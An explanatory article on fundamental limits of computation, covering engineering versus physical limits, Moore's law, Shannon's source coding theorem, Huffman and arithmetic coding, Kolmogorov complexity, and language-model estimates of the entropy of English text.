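# Fundamental Limits on Computation: Entropy, Signal Speed, Energy and the Growth of Machine Intelligence

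## Which limits are fundamental and which are engineering

A limit on computation is a bound on what any computer can do with a given amount of time, energy, space or data. Some limits are mathematical theorems, some follow from the laws of physics, and some reflect only the present state of engineering. The difference matters for judging how far computers can improve, and with them artificial intelligence (AI), which has depended heavily on faster and cheaper computing for its progress.

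The study of these bounds goes back to steam engines. Nineteenth-century physicists created thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, by working out how efficient an engine could be. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that some problems have no general method of solution. In the 1940s Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories found the limit on how much information can cross a noisy channel. Around 1960 Rolf Landauer and John Swanson at IBM began to look for similar limits on computing. Landauer and his colleague Charles Bennett later described this work in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985). They treated computation as a physical process, whether it happens in electronics, on an abacus or in a brain, and looked for limits that rest on physical principles alone.

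### Units and measures

The bit is the unit of information, equal to one choice between two equally likely options. A system that can be in any of N distinguishable states holds log₂ N bits. *The Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) gives the example of three particles, each with a spin that points one of two ways. Together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, so they hold 3 bits. An observer who learns the direction of one spin narrows the eight possibilities to four and gains log₂(8/4) = 1 bit.

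Researchers count the work in AI models in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 FLOP. A modern AI chip performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP every second. Researchers usually compare quantities this large by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million is six orders of magnitude more than one.

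Two further measures describe how data moves, and people often confuse them. Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, or between starting and finishing a step. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link or memory can move per second. A lorry carrying 10,000 disks of 20 terabytes each (a terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits) on a ten-hour drive moves 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bits in 36,000 seconds, or about 44 trillion bits per second. That is more than 400 times the bandwidth of an optical fibre running at 100 billion bits per second, which would need about six months to carry the same load. But the lorry's latency is ten hours, while the first bit through the fibre arrives within a few thousandths of a second, so the lorry is useless for a short question that needs a quick answer.

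A second lorry would double the bandwidth without changing the latency. Spending more usually increases bandwidth, because an owner can add more links side by side, but it does not reduce latency in the same way.

### Theorems, laws of physics and engineering limits

Shannon's limit on compression is mathematical. A lossless code represents a message in bits so that a reader can recover it exactly. Shannon proved that such a code can't use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source, which is the average information in each symbol. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses therefore needs at least a thousand bits on average, whatever program compresses it. No experiment or new material could change this limit, because it follows from the definitions.

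The speed of light is a limit of physics. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second in vacuum, so a message from London to New York needs at least 18 thousandths of a second, however good the equipment. This limit rests on evidence rather than proof. Frank argues that such limits can be trusted over many decades because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover every phenomenon that experiments can currently reach. He adds that if this understanding is seriously wrong, pushing against the limits is a likely way to find out.

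The clock speed of silicon chips is an example of an engineering limit. A processor works in steps, and a regular electrical pulse, the clock, sets their pace. The first single-chip microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 pulses per second, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012). By 2004 Intel was developing a chip to run at 4 billion pulses per second (4 gigahertz), more than 5,000 times faster. Clock speeds then stopped rising. Intel abruptly cancelled the project because the chip used so much power in so small an area that it was awkward to cool, according to *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014). Other manufacturers also stayed between 1 and 6 gigahertz. Industry forecasters had expected 10 gigahertz from a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

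The cause was heat. A chip's switching power rises in proportion to the clock frequency and to the square of the supply voltage. For decades engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so the power per unit of area stayed roughly constant. This was called Dennard scaling, and it broke down around the time Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz chip. Manufacturers responded by putting several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. Suppose two cores each run at half the original frequency and 80 per cent of the original voltage. Each uses 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 of the original power, so the pair completes as many steps as before on 64 per cent of the power, if the work divides evenly between them.

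Physics allows a faster clock. Markov mentions experimental devices called quantum dots that can switch around a trillion times per second, although they make it hard to communicate across a chip. The limit of a few gigahertz comes from the kind of silicon circuit used, the way heat is removed from it, and the price customers will pay.

Some limits are partly fundamental and partly a matter of engineering. Markov sorts limits into five levels: fundamental, material, device, circuit, and system. A practical obstacle often involves several levels. For instance, the delay along a copper wire inside a chip depends on the speed of electromagnetic waves, the resistance of copper, and how close the designers have placed the neighbouring wires. Better engineering can reduce the last two contributions but not the first.

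### Moore's law

Moore's law is an observed trend, not a theorem or a law of physics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The Intel 4004 had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and doubling every two years would give 77 billion by 2021. The largest processors of 2021 did have tens of billions, and Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows the counts staying close to the predicted line throughout those 50 years.

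Moore's law is an industrial trend, not a physical law, however long it has held. Each doubling happened because companies found new materials, tools and designs and judged the investment worthwhile. By 2014, Markov writes, the insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode and its channel had thinned to a few atoms. At that thickness, current leaks through, and a few missing atoms can alter the transistor's performance. Engineers responded by reshaping the transistor as an upright fin with the control electrode wrapped around it, which allowed several more generations of shrinking. If they had failed or the money had run out, Moore's law would have ended then without contradicting anything in physics. The shrinking must still end at some point because transistors are made of atoms, which have a finite size.

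In *What's next for computing?*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey (2026) compared transistor counts for central processors from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The counts come from a public database that Koomey built with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which released it on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

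Other regularities that engineers call laws have the same status. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a feature in MIT Technology Review, lists trends in computation per joule, magnetic storage density and optical fibre capacity, all of which have weakened. These slowdowns do not show that computers are close to a fundamental limit, because each is evidence about one route to better machines and other routes may remain open. Volkan Gurses writes in MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) that the easy shrinking of transistors has stalled, but that the laws of physics still leave plenty of room for improvement.

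### Loose limits, tight limits and changed tasks

A fundamental limit may have no practical effect because machines are nowhere near it. Markov calls such a limit loose, and calls a limit tight if it obstructs long-term improvement in something engineers care about, such as speed or energy use. He cites two sets of bounds from quantum physics and gravitation, one of which would let Moore's law continue for another 150 years and the other for another 600. The industry's 2014 consensus, which took account of manufacturing and cost, gave it 10 to 20 years. Koomey's data fit the industry estimate, so the engineering forecast was far more useful for planning a chip factory than the bounds from basic physics.

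Bennett and Landauer wrote in 1985 that the limits physicists had found so far were "terribly far away from the real limits of modern technology" and did not claim to be guiding engineers. A wide gap between present machines and a physical bound is still informative, because it means that physics leaves room for large gains. Markov draws that conclusion about energy, where he thinks the gap may allow greater rewards than in other areas. He considers reasonably tight limits rare. His main example of one is a 1988 result by Fisher on how much time parallel computers can save when their parts occupy space and signals take time to travel between them.

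Every theorem and law of physics applies under stated conditions, and engineers can sometimes work outside those conditions. Markov writes that when a limit blocks progress, "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it".

His example comes from the way factories make chips. They shine light through a patterned mask on to silicon with a light-sensitive coating, and the light prints the circuit. In the nineteenth century the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how small a spot a lens can form. The diameter is about

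d = λ / (2 NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how widely the lens gathers light and how strongly the surrounding medium bends it. The best modern optics reach an NA of about 1.4. Chip factories long relied on lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), for which the formula gives 193 / 2.8, or about 69 nanometres. On that reckoning, transistors with 65-nanometre features should have been out of reach.

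Manufacturers nevertheless used the same lasers for the chip generations labelled 45 nanometres down to 14. These labels are not exact widths, but the finest features were well below 69 nanometres. Manufacturers lit the mask from carefully chosen angles. Software predicted how the image would blur and shifted the edges of the mask to compensate, sometimes until the mask no longer resembled the intended circuit. They also printed dense patterns in several rounds.

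Abbe's formula held throughout, although Markov remarks that some limits "are formulated to be broken". The formula limits how sharp a spot a lens can form, but the factories needed only the right pattern on the finished silicon, which they could get from a blurred image of a distorted mask. Leading manufacturers have since moved to extreme ultraviolet light, and the same formula applies with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

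Engineers can also work around limits that look more absolute. Shannon's bound on compression applies to codes that preserve a message exactly, but a photograph or song usually takes far less space because viewers and listeners tolerate small losses. The speed of light sets the minimum delay in fetching data from another continent, so companies keep copies close to their users. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, but Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but Markov points out that programmers routinely answer the question for particular programs when they check each other's code.

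These cases don't violate the bounds. Each way around a limit loses some detail, needs extra storage, runs more slowly, or works only on some inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. A bank cannot accept a lossy copy of its accounts, and storing copies nearby doesn't help when a distant machine has not yet computed the answer.

Other mathematical limits are weaker because they are conjectures. Computer scientists widely expect that certain scheduling and design problems have no fast general solution, and decades of failed attempts to find one support this view. Markov stresses that most such claims remain unproved and usually concern the worst case, and that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier.

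The main limits on computing bound quite different resources:

| Limit | Resource it bounds | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound | Average length of a losslessly compressed message | Mathematics |
| Channel capacity | Rate of reliable communication over a noisy link | Mathematics |
| Bounds on learning from examples | Amount of data a learner needs | Mathematics |
| Speed of light | Latency over a given distance | Physics |
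| Fisher's limit on parallel computing | Time that many processors need for a shared task | Mathematics, applied to signals of finite speed |
| Landauer limit | Energy per erased bit | Physics |
| Quantum speed limits | Operations per second from a given amount of energy | Physics |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits in a region of given size and energy | Physics |
| Undecidability | Existence of a program that solves every case of a problem | Mathematics |
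| Lower bounds on hard problems | Number of steps, or amount of memory | Mathematics |

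## The entropy bound on lossless compression

No lossless compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, including the empty one. For example, there are eight files of three bits and only seven shorter files. A compressor that shortened all eight would have to give at least two of them the same compressed form, and the decompressor could not tell which one to restore.

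Large savings are rarer still. Nandakumar (2017) proves in *Introduction to Lossless Compression* that a compressor can shorten at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 of the n-bit files by k bits or more, because only that many files of n − k bits or fewer exist. Fewer than one file in 512 can be shortened by at least 10 bits, and fewer than one in 600 billion billion billion by at least 100 bits.

Compression programs nevertheless shrink most documents considerably, because the files people keep are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible files, most of which look like random noise. A compressor gives short codes to the kinds of file that are likely to occur and makes some of the others slightly longer. Nandakumar concludes that the useful quantity is a compressor's average output length when some files are more probable than others, and that its worst case is not worth studying.

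### Entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) analysed compression using probability. He set aside what messages mean and treated each as a selection from a set of possible messages. He modelled whatever produces them, whether a person at a telegraph or a measuring instrument, as a source that emits symbols with certain probabilities.

A symbol with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A symbol that turns up half the time carries 1 bit, one that turns up an eighth of the time carries 3 bits, and one that is certain carries none. The entropy of the source is the average over its symbols:

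H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where Σ means a sum over all the symbols, and −log₂ p is another way to write log₂(1/p).

Shannon showed that this formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and not depend on whether a choice happens in one step or several. For example, a choice among options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The formula gives 1.46 bits either way. Shannon added that the definition's real justification lay in its consequences.

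More predictable sources have lower entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.469 bits, and one that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has 0.081 bits.

Shannon's own example is a source that emits four letters independently of one another:

| Letter | Probability | Information (bits) | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
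| B | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. A fixed-length code would need 2 bits per letter. The code in the table matches each codeword's length to the information in its letter, so it averages exactly 1.75. The message ABACAD becomes 01001100111. A reader can split this string into letters without separators because no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes.

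### Why no code can beat the entropy

The textbook chapter *Preliminaries* sets out the usual modern proof, which combines two inequalities. The Kraft inequality limits how many short codewords a code can have. Gibbs' inequality then implies that no codeword lengths within that limit can have an average below the entropy.

Take a prefix code whose longest codeword has L bits, and list all 2ᴸ strings of L bits. A codeword of length l is the beginning of 2ᴸ⁻ˡ of these strings. No string can begin with two different codewords, since one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The groups of strings therefore do not overlap, and together they contain at most 2ᴸ strings. Dividing by 2ᴸ gives the Kraft inequality:

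Σ 2⁻ˡ ≤ 1.

For a prefix code, the sum cannot exceed 1. A 1-bit codeword adds 1/2 to it, a 2-bit codeword adds 1/4, and so on. The code for A, B, C and D has a sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so a designer could shorten one codeword only by lengthening another. Lengths of 1, 2, 2 and 2 would add up to 5/4, so no prefix code has them. Conversely, a prefix code exists for any set of lengths that keeps the sum at or below 1.

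Leon Kraft proved this inequality for prefix codes in 1949. As *Generalized Forms of the Kraft Inequality for Finite-State Encoders* (2026) recounts, Brockway McMillan extended it seven years later to every code that can be decoded in only one way, including those that are not prefix codes. One proof raises the Kraft sum, K, to the power n. The result has one term, 2⁻ᵐ, for each message of n symbols that the code turns into m bits. At most 2ᵐ messages can have a coded length of m, so the terms for each m add up to at most 1. Since m can be no larger than nL, where L is the length of the longest codeword, Kⁿ is at most nL. If K were greater than 1, Kⁿ would grow exponentially with n and eventually exceed nL, which is impossible.

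Gibbs' inequality compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, for the same symbols:

−Σ p log₂ p ≤ −Σ p log₂ q,

with equality only when p and q are identical. It follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1. Putting x = q/p and averaging gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0,

and this is Gibbs' inequality rearranged, apart from the base of the logarithm.

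Now take any decodable code, with codeword lengths l and Kraft sum K. Define q = 2⁻ˡ/K for each symbol. These numbers add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and each length equals log₂(1/q) + log₂(1/K). The average length is therefore

Σ p l = Σ p log₂(1/q) + log₂(1/K).

The first term on the right is at least H by Gibbs' inequality, and the second is at least zero because K is at most 1. The average length is therefore at least H for any code.

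The bound applies to the average length, and a particular message may compress to fewer bits, though rarely far fewer. *Preliminaries* includes Barron's result that the chance of a prefix code using at least a bits fewer than log₂(1/p) for a message of probability p is at most 2⁻ᵃ. The chance of saving 10 bits or more is therefore at most 1 in 1,024, however long the message.

### How close a code can come

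The code for A, B, C and D meets the bound exactly only because the symbols' probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the ideal codeword for heads would be 0.152 bits long, but codewords must have a whole number of bits. Rounding each ideal length up always gives a workable code, since longer codewords use less of the Kraft budget, and it adds less than 1 bit per symbol to the average length. But when the entropy is only 0.469 bits per symbol, adding half a bit per symbol makes the message more than twice the minimum length.

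The remedy is to give codewords to blocks of symbols. Two tosses of this coin come up heads-heads 81 per cent of the time. If that pair has the codeword 0 and the other three pairs have 10, 110 and 111, the average is 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 per toss. The best code for blocks of three averages 0.533 per toss. Rounding still adds less than 1 bit per block, or less than 1/N of a bit per symbol for blocks of N symbols. A designer can therefore get as close to the entropy as desired by making N large enough. This result and the lower bound together form Shannon's source coding theorem.

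Shannon also explained the result by looking at what long messages are like. In 1,000 tosses of the same coin, the number of heads will almost certainly be close to 900. Any particular sequence with exactly 900 heads has a probability of

0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁴⁶⁹.

Almost every run of the coin produces a sequence with about this probability, so there must be about 2⁴⁶⁹ such sequences. They are called typical sequences, and they make up a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but it is only one sequence, so it hardly ever occurs.

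A code can number the typical sequences, which takes about 469 bits. One more bit indicates whether the sequence is typical, and in the rare cases when it isn't, the sender transmits all 1,000 tosses. At this length the count of typical sequences is only approximate, but the error per toss shrinks as the sequences get longer. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon proved that, for sources in general, long messages of N symbols behave almost as if there were just 2ᴺᴴ of them, all equally likely.

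Shorter codes fail because they have too few labels. With 10 per cent fewer bits, there would be about 2⁴²² labels for 2⁴⁶⁹ sequences, enough for only one in 2⁴⁷. For any coding method, including those with variable lengths, the chance of recovering n symbols from noticeably fewer than nH bits goes to zero as n grows, according to a theorem in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Long blocks have two drawbacks. The encoder must wait for a whole block before it can send anything, and Shannon noted that near-ideal coding generally requires a long delay. The list of codewords also doubles in length with each extra toss, so nobody could store the list for blocks of 1,000 tosses. Practical compression needed methods that avoid such lists.

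### Huffman coding and arithmetic coding

In 1951 David Huffman was a graduate student in Robert Fano's class at MIT. Fano had found a good but imperfect way to build codes, and he offered to excuse students from the final exam if they solved a coding problem. Huffman did not know that the problem was open and that Fano himself had worked on it. Moffat (2019) retells the story in *Huffman Coding*. After months of failure, Huffman threw his notes away, and the next morning he realised that they contained the answer.

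Huffman's method builds the best possible code for single symbols by joining the rarest ones first. Moffat's example is a file of 21 letters in which a occurs 10 times, b 6 times, c twice, and d, e and f once each.

1. Join e and f, two of the rarest letters, into a group of weight 2.
2. Join c and d into a group of weight 3.
3. Join these two groups, which are now the lightest items, into a group of weight 5.
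4. Join that group with b, for a weight of 11.
5. Join the result with a, for a weight of 21.

Each codeword has one bit for every join that included its letter, so a gets one bit, b gets two and each of the other letters gets four. Suitable codewords are 0, 10, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The whole file takes 10 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 42 bits, compared with an entropy of 41.5 bits for its 21 letters.

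Huffman's method works because some optimal code gives the two rarest symbols the longest codewords, differing only in the last bit. Swapping codewords can put any optimal code in this form without increasing the average length. The method can therefore merge the two symbols without giving up optimality, which leaves the same problem with one fewer symbol.

Huffman codewords still have whole numbers of bits, which is wasteful when one symbol is very common. Suppose the letter a has a probability of 0.8, and b and c have 0.1 each. Huffman's method gives them the codewords 0, 10 and 11, which average 1.2 bits per letter, while the entropy is 0.92. The message aaaabaaa becomes 000010000, which is 9 bits.

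Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, with the first 80 per cent for a, the next 10 per cent for b and the last 10 per cent for c. It keeps the part for the message's first letter, divides that part in the same proportions, keeps the part for the second letter, and so on to the end of the message.

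| Letter | Start of interval | End of interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| a | 0 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| a | 0 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 |
| b | 0.32768 | 0.36864 | 0.04096 |
| a | 0.32768 | 0.36045 | 0.03277 |
| a | 0.32768 | 0.35389 | 0.02621 |
| a | 0.32768 | 0.34865 | 0.02097 |

The encoder then looks for the shortest string of bits that identifies the final interval. The string 010101, read as a binary fraction, is 21/64 or 0.328125. Every number whose binary digits begin with these 6 bits lies between 21/64 and 22/64, which is inside the interval, so they are enough.

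A decoder given the same probabilities and the message length, eight letters, repeats the divisions. The number 0.328125 is below 0.8, so the first letter is a. It is below 0.64, 0.512 and 0.4096, so the next three letters are also a. In the fifth division it falls in the part for b, and in the last three it falls in the part for a.

The width of the final interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, which is the probability of the message. Common letters barely narrow the interval, so each adds only a fraction of a bit. Moffat shows that an arithmetic code needs at most 2 bits more than log₂(1/p) for an entire message of probability p. Working programs use 32-bit whole numbers and send bits as soon as they are settled, which loses very little compression. Decoding is slower than with a Huffman code. Jarek Duda's newer method, asymmetric numeral systems, also carries fractions of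 a bit from one letter to the next, but stores them in a whole number that grows as the message proceeds.

An overhead of 2 bits on a file of millions means that engineers have almost reached the bound for given probabilities. Any large improvement in lossless compression has to come from better probabilities. Arithmetic coding is well suited to using them, because the probabilities can change at every symbol as long as the encoder and decoder make the same changes.

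### Sources with memory

In most real data, each symbol depends on the ones before it. For example, a source might emit heads or tails and repeat its previous symbol 90 per cent of the time. In the long run half its symbols are heads, so a code based on frequencies alone would use 1 bit per symbol. But after heads, the probability of heads again is 0.9, and likewise for tails, so each new symbol carries only 0.469 bits on average.

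Shannon defined the entropy of a source with memory as the value that the average uncertainty of the next symbol, given the previous N − 1 symbols, approaches as N grows. This uncertainty never rises with N, because extra knowledge cannot increase it on average. In the example, it reaches its limit of 0.469 bits once one previous symbol is known. The limit is called the entropy rate, and it replaces H in the source coding theorem for such sources.

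English has dependencies over much longer distances. Shannon illustrated them by generating random text that matched more and more of the statistics of English. When he chose each letter according to the two before it, he got pronounceable nonsense such as "pondenome" and "grocid". When he chose each word according to the one before it, the output included the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer".

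The proof is more complicated for a compressor with memory, which changes its codewords as it goes. *Generalized Forms of the Kraft Inequality for Finite-State Encoders* notes that the Kraft inequality then no longer applies directly to individual symbols. It still applies if the whole file counts as one symbol and its compressed form as one codeword, so memory does not let a compressor beat the bound. The average compressed length can, however, fall slightly below the entropy when something outside the file, such as a computer's directory, records where the file ends, because the compressed files then need not form a prefix code. The saving is about the logarithm of the entropy, or at most about 21 bits for a file with a million bits of entropy.

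Shannon also assumed that a source is ergodic, which roughly means that every long stretch of its output has the same statistics. A source whose output was all English or all German, depending on a random choice at the start, would not be ergodic. Each language would have its own entropy rate, so the length of a compressed file would depend on the language.

### The cost of a wrong model

Designers rarely know the true probabilities. They build a code from a model that assigns probabilities q, while the source follows p. Each symbol then takes log₂(1/q) bits, apart from rounding, and the average is the cross-entropy:

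−Σ p log₂ q = H + D, where D = Σ p log₂(p/q).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the source. It is never negative, by Gibbs' inequality, and is zero only when the model matches the source exactly. Any error in the model's probabilities therefore lengthens the average message by D bits per symbol.

For the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the costs are:

| Probability of heads in the model | Cross-entropy (bits per toss) | Excess over the entropy |
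|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.1 | 3.005 | 2.536 |

A small error in the model's probabilities lengthens the file only slightly. Treating the coin as fair uses 1 bit per toss, the same as no compression. A model that assigns high probability to the wrong side triples the length of the file. A model that gives some symbol zero probability has infinite cross-entropy if that symbol ever occurs, because the symbol has no codeword.

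Cross-entropy is also what developers reduce when they train language models, so such a model can serve as the predictor in a compressor, as the online course chapter *Coding Theory* explains.

### Single files and Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source, and a single file may not have an obvious source. Shannon discussed a machine that calculates the digits of π. Its output involves no chance, so its entropy is zero, and nobody needs to transmit the digits because a second machine could calculate them at the other end. Yet the digits look random, and a compressor that only counts how often each digit occurs would still need about 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) per digit.

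In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure that applies to single files. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the file and then stops. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. Changing the programming language changes a file's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in another through an interpreter whose length does not depend on the file.

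The counting argument also applies to programs, so fewer than one n-bit file in 512 has a Kolmogorov complexity of n − 10 or less. If a computer can calculate a source's probabilities, the average Kolmogorov complexity per symbol of its messages approaches the entropy rate as the messages get longer.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every file. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all files in order of length, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a file must exist, by the counting argument. But the extended program prints it and is only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, so the file's complexity is far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs if the threshold is raised.

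Compressing a file proves that it is compressible, but there is no general way to prove that a file cannot be made shorter. Trying every short program in turn does not work, because some of them run forever and no general method can identify all of those. Ordinary compressors cannot shrink an encrypted archive of a million blank pages, although a short program containing the key could reproduce it.

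### What the theorem leaves open

The source coding theorem assumes that the source's probabilities are fixed, and that the receiver must recover the message exactly and knows nothing else about it. Further compression is possible when any of these conditions does not hold.

Lossy compression does not require exact recovery. Suppose the recovered copy of a record of fair coin tosses may contain 11 errors in every 100 tosses. Leaving out half the tosses and letting the receiver guess them would halve the size, but it would produce about 25 errors per 100. Shannon's theory of lossy coding shows that a well-designed code for long records can achieve the same size, half a bit per toss, with only 11. Lossy compression also has a lower bound on size, which depends on how much error the user will accept.

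Shared knowledge can shorten a message much more. Shannon mentioned the standard greeting telegrams of his day, in which a short sequence of numbers stood for a sentence or two. The telegraph offices at both ends had the same list of greetings, so they needed to send only a greeting's position on the list. Similarly, a decompressor with a copy of a film built in could restore it from a single bit. The receiver must still have obtained the shared information at some point, so a fair measure of compression includes the size of the decompressor.

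The sender does not even have to know what the receiver has. Suppose the sender holds three bits and the receiver holds a copy in which at most one bit is wrong. The sender can sort the eight possible strings into four pairs of opposites, such as 000 with 111 and 001 with 110, and send 2 bits to identify the pair that contains its string. The two strings in a pair differ in all three places, so only one of them can be within one bit of the receiver's copy. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved the general result in 1973. For long messages, the sender needs only as many bits as the uncertainty that remains given the receiver's data, even without seeing that data.

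The theorem also allows a better model of the source to improve compression. Treating the source that repeats its previous symbol 90 per cent of the time as a series of fair tosses gives an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. A code that looks back one symbol will average less than half a bit. This is consistent with the bound, because the entropy rate was always 0.469 bits per symbol and the first calculation ignored the source's memory. The exact probabilities of real sources are unknown, so the average size that the best available compressor achieves is only an upper limit on the entropy rate, and a better predictor may lower that limit.

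## How close language models come to the entropy of text

Large language models predict text better than earlier methods, so they give the lowest estimates of its entropy. A model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and average four or five characters in English. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text.

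### From prediction to compression

Any such model becomes a lossless compressor when an arithmetic coder uses its predicted probabilities to encode each token. The receiver runs an identical copy of the model on the text decoded so far, gets the same probabilities, and uses them to decode the next token.

A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.9 and 0.99 therefore take 1 + 5.64 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 6.8 bits, more than four-fifths of which come from the token with probability 0.02. The average per token over a long text is the model's cross-entropy, so developers who train a model to reduce it are already training for maximum compression, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues pointed out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The conversion also works in reverse. If adding a certain character makes a compressed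 file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that character a probability of 2⁻³, or 1/8.

Practical coders store probabilities as whole numbers, which can waste bits when the vocabulary is large. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built around a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If the coder splits its interval into 65,536 parts and reserves one for each token so that none has zero probability, only a quarter of the interval is left to divide according to the model's predictions. This adds about 2 bits per token. Splitting the interval into 16.8 million parts reduces the overhead to 0.004 bits.

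Developers usually give cross-entropy in nats per token. Multiplying by 1.44 converts nats to bits, and dividing by the average number of characters in a token then gives bits per character. A character of plain English normally occupies one byte, so bits per character and bits per byte are almost the same.

### Estimates from human readers

Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* started from tables of letter frequencies. Twenty-six equally likely letters would carry 4.70 bits each. Allowing for how common each letter is lowers the figure to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. The tables stopped at three-letter sequences, although English has patterns that run across whole sentences.

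Shannon therefore used a human predictor. The subject guessed each character of an unfamiliar passage, choosing from 26 letters and the space, until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess. A list of the number of guesses each character took, mostly ones, contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to reconstruct the text. With a language model, the receiver uses a copy of the model in place of the twin.

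Guess numbers don't record how confident the subject was, so they give only a range for the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second guess is right in all other cases. The subject may have faced an 80 to 20 split between two characters every time, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per character. Alternatively, 60 per cent of the characters may have been certain and the rest an even choice between two. The guess numbers would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per character.

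Shannon proved lower and upper limits of this kind and applied them to samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 characters, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These figures come from only 100 samples, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. The lower limit also applies only to a reader who knows 100 characters, and Shannon expected that structure across paragraphs and chapters might make English even more predictable.

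Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, removed the ambiguity by asking subjects to bet on the next character at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who stakes a fraction q of the available capital on the correct character ends the round with 27q times as much. After n characters, a subject who began with one unit of capital has S units, where

log₂ S = n log₂ 27 − Σ log₂(1/q).

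The last sum is the length of an arithmetic code that uses the stakes as probabilities, so the code length can be calculated from the winnings. Kontoyiannis, an information theorist, reports results of 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. At that rate, a subject's capital grows about elevenfold with each character. The figure is an upper limit on the entropy, because a better gambler would win more.

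### Estimates from language models

In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human subject with LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on a million tokens of text8, a standard file of Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. The model's cross-entropy gave an upper limit of 0.709 bits per character on the text's entropy, and the compressed text took 0.710. Because LLaMA's training data appears to have included Wikipedia, the team also tested 100,000 tokens from a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, and the limit rose to 0.85. This book may also have been in the training data, because Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books, which may already have been online elsewhere.

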